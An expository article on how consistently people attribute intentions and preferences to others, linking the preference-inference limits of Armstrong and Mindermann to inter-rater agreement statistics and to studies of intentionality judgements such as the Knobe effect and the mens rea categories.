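# How far people agree when they attribute intentions and preferences to others

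## Why agreement between observers matters, and how it is measured

People constantly judge what others want, what they meant to do and where they went wrong. Such a judgement is called an attribution, the person making it is the observer, and the person being judged is the target. For example, a juror may decide that a driver swerved on purpose, or a shop assistant may guess that a customer would rather browse undisturbed. Psychologists have compared different observers' attributions since the 1920s, and statisticians have developed many measures of agreement.

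Agreement between observers now has practical importance in artificial intelligence. Engineers who want a machine to act in someone's interest would like it to learn what that person values by watching what the person does. An obvious way to check what the machine has learned is to compare it with what human observers conclude from the same behaviour. If the observers draw very different conclusions, there is no single standard for judging the machine.

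### What behaviour leaves open

At an office party, a woman walks up to the last slice of cake, looks at it and walks on. Perhaps she does not want it. She may want it but be on a diet, or want it but wrongly believe that a colleague has claimed it. A much stranger explanation is that she craves the cake but has a mind that reliably picks whatever action serves her cravings worst. All of these explanations fit her behaviour equally well. Each combines a claim about what she wants with a claim about how she turns wants into action, and an observer who changes one claim can always adjust the other so that the explanation still fits.

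Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) expressed this observation mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. It describes a person with three objects. The reward function R assigns a number to how much the person values each action in each situation. The policy π is what the person does in each situation. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An account of the person is a pair (p, R), and it fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

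Suppose an onlooker knows the woman's policy π completely, including every choice she would make in situations that never arise. For any reward function, some planner still yields π, namely the one that returns π no matter which reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Using a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever policy a machine adopts on the woman's behalf, it falls short under some reward function by at least half of the worst possible shortfall.

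When many explanations fit the same data, as often happens, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Surprisingly, the paper shows that this does not help here. The negative of a planner p, written −p, reverses the sign of every reward before it acts, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Reversing both the planner and the reward therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged, because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. In the cake case, suppose R gives −1 for taking the slice and 0 for walking on, and p chooses the action with the highest reward. The woman walks on. If both are reversed, taking the slice is worth +1 and walking on is still worth 0, but the planner chooses the action with the lowest reward, so she walks on again.

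The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. A program that describes (p, R) needs only a short extra instruction to describe (−p, −R), so the two are about equally complex. We therefore can't tell, by choosing the simpler account, whether a woman dislikes cake or craves it and always acts against her cravings.

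Some absurd accounts are even simpler than the sensible one. In one, the woman wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. In another, she always wants to do exactly what she is doing, so she never makes a mistake. Neither account is much longer than a description of π. A sensible account has to add the details of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price she would pay for chocolate, and why the number has less effect with wine. This part of the argument is weaker than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a sensible account. The result about reversed pairs also assumes a programming language in which reversing a sign takes little code, which is true of ordinary languages.

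The paper illustrates this with a poker hand. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house that loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, which are heavily in her favour. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money, and read his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational under either, given what she would believe about Bob's cards in each case. A human observer could probably tell which is true by watching her on other evenings, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such an observer already makes many assumptions.

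So choosing between the explanations requires something beyond the behaviour. In the cake example, a mild assumption would be enough, namely that what people do usually serves their wants better than most other things they could have done. This is plausible, and nearly everyone believes it, but it is a claim about how rational people are, and it did not come from watching the woman's steps. The paper calls such claims normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what someone values or how rational they are that observed behaviour alone cannot establish.

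### Consensus and accuracy

Most people find this hard to accept because they break such ties all day and seem to succeed. Armstrong and Mindermann write in their conclusion that human judgements about other people's preferences and irrationality are "often correlated from human to human". The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so if observers agree, they must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A machine with the same assumptions could draw the same conclusions.

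The argument rests on an empirical premise, and the paper does not quantify "often". Elsewhere, the paper relies on disagreement to show that a sensible account contains information beyond the behaviour itself. It cites evidence that Americans and Indians explained the same acts differently, that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling problem, and that some of them changed their minds after hearing an argument. The paper can consistently rely on both agreement and disagreement if agreement is partial. In that case, how much the shared assumptions can settle depends on how much people agree, which has to be measured.

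Armstrong has since proposed a mechanism behind the agreement. People carry what he calls an empathy module, E, which takes in someone's behaviour and returns an estimate of what that person wants, and the module differs little from one human being to the next. Write h_K for the behaviour of a target K, as others see it, and let H and J be two observers. The proposal is then that

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(K's inner history).

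H and J, who watch from outside, and K, who applies the same faculty to private thoughts and deliberations, all reach about the same estimate of what K wants. Armstrong adds that the modules are similar but not identical across people and cultures, and that they work well only in typical situations. Within those limits, the proposal would give engineers what they need, because any ordinary observer's estimate could replace another observer's or K's own.

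The approximation sign between H and J stands for consensus, the agreement between observers of the same target. The one between J and K stands for accuracy, the match between an attribution and a criterion outside the observer. Here the criterion is the target's own account, but researchers also use the target's later behaviour.

Agreement between observers is not evidence that they are right. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses of the same event who share a prejudice may agree completely and both be wrong. If every guest at the party assumes that thin women avoid cake, they will agree about the woman whether or not she was hungry.

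Accurate observers must agree to some extent, but this requirement is weak. If two observers' ratings each correlate with the truth at some value v, they must correlate with each other at 2v² − 1 or more. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) With v at 0.9, the two observers must correlate at 0.62 or more. With v at 0.7, which would be a very good result for one person reading another, the lower limit is about zero, because each observer might have grasped a different half of the truth. The psychologist David Kenny reached a related conclusion from a model of how observers combine what they see of a person. As they get to know the person better, their accuracy can rise while their agreement may not. Much depends on whether they have seen the same behaviour and whether they attach the same meaning to it.

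Using the target's own account as the criterion raises a further difficulty. Armstrong proposes that J applies a module to K's behaviour and K applies the same module to K's own thoughts. If the module has a built-in error, J and K will share it, and their agreement will look like accuracy. People's reports of their own values are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a survey experiment in which changing the order of the questions changed the answers. Self-report is still the most direct criterion available, but measuring agreement of either kind does not settle whether that agreement makes an attribution correct.

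### Measuring agreement on categories

Many studies ask observers to sort acts into categories, such as deliberate and accidental. The simplest measure is then percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two observers choose the same category. Artstein and Poesio work through a small example in which two people classify 100 utterances as either statements or requests for information:

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
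|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A and B give the same label to 20 + 50 of the 100 utterances, so percentage agreement is 70%. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. A labels 30% of the utterances as statements and B labels 40% as statements. If each kept to these proportions but assigned the labels at random, they would both choose "statement" for 12% of the utterances and "request" for 42%. They would therefore agree on 54% of the utterances without understanding any of them.

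Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the observers achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here the chance-corrected agreement is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance. The correction also makes studies with different numbers of categories easier to compare, because two people who guess evenly between two categories will match half the time, but only a third of the time with three categories.

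The correction for chance lowers the score most when one category is rare. Suppose two observers watch 100 acts, nearly all of them deliberate. They both call the same two acts accidents, and each picks out three more that the other considers deliberate. They agree on 94 of the 100 acts, yet kappa is only 0.37. Critics have called such results a paradox because agreement seems to be both high and low. Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure, and they are right if the purpose is to tell the two kinds of act apart. When one category dominates, kappa is close to the share of one observer's rare-category acts that the other observer also puts in that category, which here is two out of five. That share is more useful for studying human error than the 94%, which mostly reflects how rare accidents are.

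With more than two observers, percentage agreement becomes the share of observer pairs who match. This is easily confused with the size of the majority. If 80% of a large group call an act deliberate and 20% do not, two people drawn at random from the group will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A majority of 70% gives 58% pairwise agreement, not far above the 50% of an even split. Most people can therefore read an act the same way while many pairs of observers disagree about it.

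Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

In Krippendorff's first example, two observers, Meg and Owen, each mark ten items with a 0 or a 1. They agree on six and disagree on four. Together they use 0 fourteen times and 1 six times, and at those rates chance would produce about 4.4 disagreements on average. Alpha is only 0.095, so their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

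Alpha works with any number of observers and with missing answers, and it can treat a small disagreement as less serious than a large one. This last feature is useful for ratings, but it makes alpha depend on how the researchers define the distance between two answers. Krippendorff computes alpha several ways for the same data, in which four observers scored twelve items from 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if any mismatch counts as total disagreement, 0.815 if only the order of the scores matters, and 0.849 if the numerical distance between them matters.

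These statistics mean little if the observers have talked to each other first. Krippendorff's rules for testing reliability, as Artstein and Poesio summarise them, require three or more observers who work independently, following fixed written instructions. When observers discuss the hard cases and settle them by vote, the data are cleaner but no longer show how far the observers would have agreed alone.

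### Measuring agreement on scales

When observers give ratings, say from 1 for "not at all deliberate" to 7 for "completely deliberate", counting only exact matches is too strict a test of agreement. Researchers usually correlate one observer's ratings with another's over the same set of targets. With a larger group, they correlate every pair of observers and take the mean, which shows how well two randomly chosen members agree on average. Some studies instead correlate each observer's ratings with the average of everyone else's. This correlation is normally higher because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings.

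The correlation between two raters' scores does not depend on how high or low each rater scores overall. If J always rates two points above H, their ratings correlate perfectly, even though J thinks the average act is deliberate and H does not. The intraclass correlation (ICC) can reflect such differences. It is the proportion of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the targets rather than from differences between raters or other noise. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates this with invented measurements of how far patients can bend their spines. True differences between the patients account for 9.6 units of variance and measurement error for 12.8, so the ICC is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43.

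The ICC comes in ten forms, which can give quite different values for the same data. Two choices between forms matter for reading studies of attribution. The first is whether to measure absolute agreement, which falls if one rater is consistently harsher than the others, or only consistency, which a constant gap between raters does not affect. The second is whether to report the reliability of one rater or of the mean of several. Koo and Li advise basing this on later use, so a procedure that will rely on one person's rating needs the single-rater figure, however many raters took part in the trial.

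Kenny's definition of consensus, from research on how people perceive each other, is a similar measure. Kenny splits the variance of ratings into a part T due to the target, a part P due to the perceiver's general leniency or severity, and a part R due to that perceiver's particular view of that target. Consensus is T / (P + T + R), the target's share of the total. In *Interpersonal Perception*, Kenny puts this share at only about 0.20 when people judge strangers at first sight, based on research going back to 1924. So roughly a fifth of the variation in first impressions comes from something about the target that observers respond to in common.

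Researchers have measured agreement well for judgements of faces, although these are judgements of traits, not intentions. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, showed photographs of 200 people to 60 students at the University of York. Ten students rated each trait on a seven-point scale, and each student rated every photograph twice. The second round measured how well people agree with themselves, which roughly limits how well they can agree with anyone else.

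When students rated how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked, their ratings correlated at 0.79 between two raters and at 0.87 between a rater's first and second attempts, so raters agreed with each other almost as much as with themselves. Ratings of dominance correlated at only 0.37 between raters, although each rater's own two attempts correlated at 0.62. This gap shows that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences in the students' views of who looked dominant, rather than from carelessness or indecision. *Dyadic person similarity predicts similarity in face judgements* (Williams and Garrido, 2026) describes agreement on social judgements of faces as low to moderate across the earlier literature, with a typical correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4 between two perceivers and considerably higher correlations for the same perceiver on two occasions.

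Researchers convert such correlations into percentages in two ways. Kramer and colleagues square them, so 0.37 for dominance becomes 14% shared taste. The squared figure is the share of variation in one rater's scores that another rater's scores could predict. Kenny's measure is already a proportion of variance, so it needs no squaring. If what two raters have in common is their response to the target, a correlation of 0.37 between them means that about 37% of the variation in each rater's scores comes from that common response. Both methods are legitimate, but comparing a squared figure from one study with an unsquared figure from another can make agreement appear to differ when it doesn't.

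The choice of targets also affects all of these numbers. Koo and Li note that a low ICC may mean that raters disagree, or only that the targets were too alike to tell apart. More varied targets can also raise measured agreement. Kramer and colleagues found a larger shared element in ratings of attractiveness than an earlier study had, and they suspect this is because the people in their photographs were aged from about 20 to 70, while those in the earlier study were no older than 37. Young raters tend to agree that older faces are less attractive. Similarly, an experimenter who films clear-cut acts will find that observers agree about them, but the result will not apply to ambiguous acts.

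### What averaging does to the figures

A study can report near-perfect reliability for judgements on which two single observers agree only slightly. The reason is an old formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. If r is the correlation between two single observers and k is the number of observers in a group, the reliability of the group's average is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

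The formula above comes from dividing the variation in each observer's ratings into a part that all observers share, of size r, and a part specific to that observer, of size 1 − r. Averaging the ratings of k observers leaves the shared part unchanged, but the observer-specific parts largely cancel, which reduces their contribution to (1 − r)/k. The shared part's proportion of the remaining variation is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to the formula.

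Kenny puts the correlation between two observers' first impressions at 0.2. At that level, the average ratings of fifty observers would correlate at about 0.93 with those of a second fifty from the same population who rated the same targets (50 × 0.2 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) = 10 / 10.8). This figure is often useful, but it applies to averages over fifty observers, and two individual observers would still correlate at only 0.2.

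The table below compares it with agreement between two individuals. The second column gives the chance that two observers, shown the same two targets, will agree on which ranks higher, assuming that ratings follow a normal distribution. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Correlation between two observers | Chance that they rank two targets the same way | Reliability of the average of 10 | Reliability of the average of 50 |
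|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.94 | 0.99 |

At a correlation of 0.2, two observers asked which of two strangers seems friendlier will give the same answer 56 times in 100. Two separate groups of fifty such observers will give the same answer about 88 times in 100 when each group's ratings are averaged, and the increase is due entirely to averaging.

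Kramer and colleagues asked students how much each person in the photographs looked like the student's own mother or father. Different students had no reason to agree, and they hardly did, with a mean pairwise correlation of 0.08 for unfamiliar faces. Yet Cronbach's alpha, the statistic that most studies of faces report, was 0.48 for the same ratings with only ten raters. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, measures the reliability of the average rating, so it can be high even when individual raters barely agree. With eighty raters, a pairwise correlation of 0.10 would produce a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90.

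The inflation also affects measures of accuracy. In Kenny's framework, agreement between a target and others is the correlation between the target's self-rating and the general view that observers hold of the target. Kenny (2021) stresses that this compares the self with many perceivers, not just one. If one observer's ratings correlate with the targets' self-reports at 0.3, and observers correlate with each other at 0.2, the average of fifty observers will correlate with the self-reports at about 0.65. Someone who reads only the 0.65 figure may easily suppose that a friend's or colleague's guesses match self-reports that closely, when the correlation for a single observer is less than half as high.

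The right figure depends on what will serve as the standard. If engineers compare a machine's inferences with the mean judgement of fifty people, they need the reliability of that mean, which may be excellent. If the machine learns from one person's judgement of each case, as it may when it learns from preference labels (records of which of two AI answers a person judged better), they need the pairwise figure. Averaging cancels only the errors that observers do not share, so a common prejudice remains however large the group. At any group size, it also discards all the private variation, including the stable part that appeared when the York students rated the same faces twice. That loss is welcome if the stable part is idiosyncrasy, but not if it reflects something that one observer knows about the target and the others do not.

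Low agreement does not always make labels unusable for machine learning either. Artstein and Poesio report simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which learning algorithms performed well with very noisy labels, provided the disagreements followed no learnable pattern. Labels with high agreement gave worse results when the remaining disagreements were systematic. A single coefficient of agreement does not distinguish random errors from consistent differences between two groups of observers.

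### Where to draw the line

Researchers have proposed conflicting scales for deciding when agreement is good enough. The best known in medicine comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate, one between 0.6 and 0.8 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Content analysts, who code texts for research, have mostly followed Krippendorff in asking for 0.8 and accepting values from 0.67 upwards for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later described 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". For intraclass correlations, Koo and Li suggest cut-offs at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 for moderate, good and excellent reliability, but warn that no standard values exist. A coefficient of 0.7 may therefore be considered substantial, moderate or good enough only for tentative conclusions, depending on the statistic and on which convention the reader knows.

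All of these cutoffs are conventions. Artstein and Poesio, after reviewing a decade of experience in their field, call the choice of an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art". Testing whether agreement is better than chance does not help much, since two observers who speak the same language will nearly always beat chance. It is more useful to know how far they fall short of perfect agreement.

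Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, think that a universal threshold for acceptable agreement is unlikely to be possible, so they worked out one for a single task. Three experts watched a video of someone moving blocks between two compartments and noted the moments of grasp and release, 300 times in all. The researchers averaged the experts' times and then simulated 4,900 more evaluators with known amounts of random and systematic error. From this they learned how large an evaluator's errors could be at any given value of Krippendorff's alpha. When they tested newly trained human evaluators, all of them scored above 0.9, well above the usual threshold of 0.8, but one still made errors too large for the purpose. The method works because timing errors can be measured in fractions of a second, so the researchers could say how large an error they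 would accept. Errors in attributing intentions and preferences have no such unit until someone decides what counts as being slightly or badly wrong about what a person wants.

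## Judging whether an act was intentional

Judgements about whether someone did something on purpose are easy to study, because an experimenter can describe an act in one sentence and ask for a rating. In 1997, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe asked people to rate 20 behaviours from 0 ("not at all" intentional) to 7 ("completely" intentional). About half of the raters first read a short definition, which said that a person acts intentionally if she has a reason for what she does and chooses to do it.

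Malle and Nelson (2003) report in *Judging Mens Rea* that two people's ratings of whether an act was intentional correlated at 0.64 on average. One person's ratings correlated at 0.80 with those of the rest of the group, and the reliability of the average rating was 0.99.

All three figures describe the same agreement in the same ratings. The correlation between two ordinary people's ratings is 0.64, and the other two figures can be calculated from it. The average of a large group consists almost entirely of the response its members share, and one person's ratings correlate with that response at the square root of 0.64, which is 0.80. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of, say, 50 raters has a reliability of 0.99, which is the correlation to expect between the averages of two groups that size.

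A correlation of 0.64 is high for judgements of this kind. Kenny gives 0.2 for first impressions of strangers, and the correlation between the York students who rated how dominant people looked was 0.37. On the assumptions used in the earlier table, two people would put a random pair of acts in the same order about 72 times in 100.

The definition did not affect how much people agreed. Malle and Nelson conclude that people already share a concept of intentional action and apply it without help. This is plausible, but the definition was so close to the word's ordinary meaning that it could hardly have changed anyone's judgment.

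In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022) repeated the study twice, with 46 and then 817 participants, after registering their plans. They again found high agreement between raters and no sign that the definition mattered. They also found that ratings made from the actor's perspective were higher on average than those made from an observer's. This difference need not lower the correlation between actors and observers.

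The gap can also reverse when something is at stake. In *Actor-Observer Differences in Intentional Action Intuitions*, Feltz, Harris and Perez (2010) had people play a game for real money. Each player had ten tokens and could put any number of them into an account that paid 12 units per token instead of 10, but cost another player 3 units per token. Players then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they had caused the loss intentionally, and answered the same question about a player who had done it to them. Average agreement was 2.5 for their own act and 3.7 for the other player's. When the account gave the other player a bonus instead, Feltz and colleagues found no such difference.

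Only 15 people supplied the figures for the harmful version. The observers were also the people who had lost money, so the gap may be due to being hurt rather than to watching. The message they saw always described a player who had put in all ten tokens, which some of the observers may not have done themselves. Still, the experiment suggests that people may describe their own intentions differently when they have done something they could be blamed for.

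### Easy acts and hard ones

A high correlation over 20 acts does not show that people agree about each of them. Suppose that ten acts are plainly deliberate, such as phoning a friend, and ten are plainly not, such as sneezing. Everyone rates the deliberate ones at around 5.5 and the others at around 1.5. Within each set of ten, each person's ratings scatter at random with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Two such raters have nothing in common except that they divide the acts into the same two sets, and yet their ratings correlate at 0.64. (The gap between the sets contributes a variance of 4 and the scatter contributes 2.25, and 4 / 6.25 = 0.64.)

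The numbers in this example are invented, and Malle and Knobe's list may have included many doubtful acts. But the average correlation could be the same either way, so a researcher would have to recalculate it for the doubtful acts alone to tell the two cases apart.

Malle and Knobe did ask about harder cases in other experiments, which Malle and Nelson also describe. In one, a novice at darts hits the triple 20, a very difficult throw, on his first try, then misses badly on his second. Of the students who read this, 77% agreed that he had wanted to hit it, but only 16% said that he had hit it intentionally. When the story had him hit the target twice in a row, which suggested he might have some skill, 55% said that the first hit was intentional. Two readers drawn at random would agree about whether the first hit was intentional 73% of the time in the first version, but only about half the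 time in the second.

In another story, David flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a film. It lands on tails, which means they go. When David wanted to go, knew what tails meant and could do no better than chance, only 3% of readers said that he had made the coin land on tails intentionally. When he could almost always get the side he wanted, 76% did. Two readers picked at random would therefore agree 94% of the time about the unskilled David and 64% of the time about the skilled one.

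Malle and Knobe concluded from such results that people look for five things before they call an act intentional: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the act will lead to it, an intention to act, the skill to succeed, and awareness of what one is doing. In the coin story, almost everyone says the act was not intentional when skill is plainly missing, and a quarter of people still say so when all five are present.

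People cannot readily state the rule they follow. Malle and Knobe asked 159 students what it means to do something intentionally. Of the 139 who offered more than a synonym, 51% mentioned intention, 39% belief, 27% desire and 23% awareness. Nobody mentioned all four, and nobody mentioned skill, although it strongly affected how people judged the dart and the coin. An engineer who wanted to give a machine the assumptions that observers share would learn more from how people judge particular acts than from how they define "intentionally".

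### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal law needs finer distinctions than intentional and unintentional. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that has shaped the law of most American states, has four categories of guilty mind. Suppose John drops planks on a cycle path and two cyclists crash. He acts purposely if he wants them to crash. He acts knowingly if he wants something else but is practically certain that they will crash, and recklessly if he is aware of a substantial risk and goes ahead. He is negligent if he fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

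Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested whether ordinary people can tell these apart. They wrote 30 three-sentence stories about John and gave each story five versions, one for each category and one in which he is blameless. Only the middle sentence changed. In the sorting experiment, 201 Americans each read one version of every story, with the legal definitions in view, and chose the category that fitted best. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, give the full breakdown of their answers, from which one can work out how often two participants would agree:

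| Category the writers intended | Share who chose it | Most common other answer | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% | Knowing (14%) | 63% |
| Knowing | 50% | Reckless (30%) | 36% |
| Reckless | 40% | Knowing (42%) | 35% |
| Negligent | 48% | Reckless (31%) | 35% |
| Blameless | 88% | Negligent (8%) | 78% |

The last column slightly understates agreement on any single story, because it pools stories that may have drawn different answers. On average, two participants agree about half the time. Random answers at the same overall rates would match about 20% of the time, so chance-corrected agreement is about 0.37. People did well at the two ends of the scale and poorly in the middle. When John was reckless, slightly more people classified him as knowing than as reckless.

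Nine professors of criminal law matched the intended category 84% of the time, so trained readers could see the distinctions in the stories. The stories stated, in phrases close to the legal definitions, that John was "practically certain" of the harm or aware of a substantial risk, so the lay participants did not have to infer what he was thinking. They disagreed about which category his state of mind belonged to. Real jurors must first infer the defendant's state of mind from his actions, so they can disagree about that too.

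Ginther and colleagues then tried clearer definitions. They removed, for example, the phrase about consciously disregarding a risk from the definition of recklessness, because someone who acts knowingly disregards a risk too. Correct answers rose from 40% to 47% for recklessness and from 48% to 63% for negligence, but fell from 88% to 78% for blameless acts. Averaged over the five categories, accuracy rose from 61% to 64%, while the chance that two participants agree stayed at 50%. (The new participants came from a different recruitment service, so small differences mean little.)

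Changing the stories helped more. When John "realizes there is some risk" instead of realising that the harm is very likely, the share of people who recognised recklessness rose from 42% to 70%. People still punished John about equally whether he acted knowingly or recklessly.

Some of the difficulty may be specific to judgements about the results of an act. In *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), Ginther, Shen and colleagues asked instead about facts, such as whether a person knew what a package contained, and found that Americans eligible for jury service applied the Code's categories largely as it assumes. In *Modeling guilty minds*, a preprint, 212 people inferred a possible smuggler's state of mind from clues such as the type of contraband and whether anyone had offered payment. Those who decided that the smuggler knew tended to rate the situation as less risky than those who called the smuggler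 reckless. This suggests that people see knowing as different in kind from being aware of a very high risk, whereas the Code treats the difference as one of degree when it deals with results. These are patterns in the group's answers, and individuals could still disagree a great deal.

People also say that someone caused harm "intentionally" when harm was not the person's purpose. Ginther and colleagues describe an experiment by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley in which an employer sends a worker to do a repair and the worker is electrocuted. Among participants who read the reckless version, 35% said the employer had acted intentionally, even when the employer had put the risk at only 3%.

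### The chairman who does not care

Knobe had found a more striking case of this in 2003. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. The second version has "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the help, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally.

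Other researchers have repeated this experiment many times. FORRT's record for *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists two large projects, both successful. One found a difference of 1.75 standard deviations between the stories, compared with 1.45 in the original.

Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) give the best estimate for a whole population in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*. They randomly assigned one story to each of 2,295 people from a random sample of German households and asked whether the chairman had acted intentionally. Of those given the harm story, 90.5% said that he had, and of those given the help story, 92.5% said that he had not.

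Two randomly chosen respondents in Knobe's study would agree 70% of the time about whether the harm was intentional and 65% of the time about whether the help was. In the German study, the figures are 83% and 86%. Nobody in the German study read both stories, but if people would answer each story as they do when they see it alone, at least 83% of the Germans would call the harm intentional and the help unintentional.

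Schmidt-Petri and colleagues also tested whether the gap between the two stories varied with people's characteristics. It was about 5 percentage points wider for women than for men, though the evidence for this was weak, and about 11 points wider for people in managerial positions. It was about 20 points narrower for first-generation immigrants, who were less likely than native Germans to call the harm intentional and more likely to call the help intentional. The children of immigrants did not differ measurably from natives, and personality made no difference. The researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so they present these results as hypotheses for further study. Together, the characteristics barely improved predictions of a person's answer once the story was known.

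The result for immigrants could be due to some of them misunderstanding the question. If roughly a quarter had done so and answered at random, both of the group's answers would have moved towards 50% by about the amount observed. The study does not show that this happened, but researchers would have to rule it out before concluding that immigrants have a different concept of intention.

### Does moral judgement belong to the concept?

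The chairman's state of mind seems to be the same in both stories, since he foresees a side effect and doesn't care about it. If "intentionally" described only what was in his head, people should give the same answer to both. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about why they don't. In *The Knobe Effect*, Feltz sorts the explanations into those that appeal to the concept of intentional action and those that do not.

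Knobe treats moral judgement as part of the concept of intentional action. In *The Concept of Intentional Action*, he considers whether everyday psychology, commonly thought to exist mainly to predict and explain behaviour, has also been shaped by other uses, such as deciding whom to praise and blame. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, point out that people blame the chairman for a harm he merely foresaw but do not praise him for a benefit he merely foresaw. If people use the word "intentionally" to assign blame and praise, it makes sense that they call the harm intentional but not the benefit, and on this account they are not mistaken.

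Others think that the concept of intentional action is not itself moral, but that something interferes with how people apply it. Malle and Nelson, and separately the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer, suggest that dislike of the chairman affects people's answers. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman think that respondents avoid saying he harmed the environment unintentionally because it would sound like an excuse. According to Shen and colleagues, Machery (2008) objects that Knobe has no principled way to separate a person's grasp of a concept from passing influences on how they use it.

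Knobe and Burra's main evidence against these views is that a small change of wording changes people's answers. When Knobe asked whether the chairman had harmed the environment "intentionally", 87% said yes. When he asked other people whether it was the chairman's "intention" to harm it, only 29% did. When the philosopher Hugh McCann asked the same people both questions, the gap grew to 80% against 12%, so at least two thirds of them must have said that the chairman did it intentionally but that it was not his intention. It is not obvious why dislike or politeness would distort answers about the adverb so much more than answers about the noun.

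On a compromise view that Knobe and Burra trace to Michael Bratman and Alfred Mele, an intentional act requires some intention, but not necessarily an intention to do that very thing. The chairman can therefore harm the environment intentionally without intending to, because he intends to start the programme. But this does not explain why people judge the two stories differently, since he intends to start the programme in both.

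Malle's *The Moral Dimension of Intentionality Judgments* discusses a related finding by Knobe that people who judge an act with moral consequences seem to ignore whether the person had the skill to do it, although they consider skill when they judge an almost identical act without such consequences. If that is right, people do not apply the five conditions from the dart and coin experiments in the same way to every act, and Malle notes that this casts doubt on whether there is a single everyday concept of intentional action.

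In the survey by Schmidt-Petri and colleagues, some people did not show the effect, and its strength varied between groups. The researchers conclude that no single explanation can be right, but one mechanism could produce all of this variation if people differ in how bad they think it is to harm the environment.

The agreement of nine in ten German respondents does not settle the dispute, because the majority could be using the word "intentionally" correctly, as Knobe holds, or sharing an error, as his critics hold. Either way, their answer depends partly on what they think of the harm, so it is poor evidence of what the chairman wanted. A machine that took "he harmed it intentionally" to mean "he wanted to harm it" would be wrong about him, even though nearly every observer agreed on the label.

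### Other languages and cultures

Knobe and Burra suspected that philosophers had mistakenly linked acting intentionally with having an intention because the English words sound alike. Other languages may build the adverb from a word for knowing or wanting, so they tested Hindi speakers from South Asian student clubs at Princeton and Yale. The difference between harm and help appeared in this group too. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues rightly object that students at two American universities cannot represent Hindi speakers in general.

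Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, tested the effect much more broadly, in eleven groups of adults from eight very different cultures. In rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu, the effect was reversed, and people were more likely to call the good side effect intentional than the bad one. Follow-up experiments suggested that the wording did not cause the reversal, which might have to do with the status of the person in the story.

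Some evidence suggests that people in different cultures also apply the legal categories differently. Shen and colleagues describe a study in which Justin Levinson gave accounts of crimes to students in Beijing, at Harvard and at Berkeley. The offender's state of mind was ambiguous, and the Chinese students chose more culpable states of mind on average. High agreement within one country, such as the 83% and 86% in Germany, may therefore reflect assumptions that are common there but not everywhere.

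## Inferring goals and preferences from movement and choice

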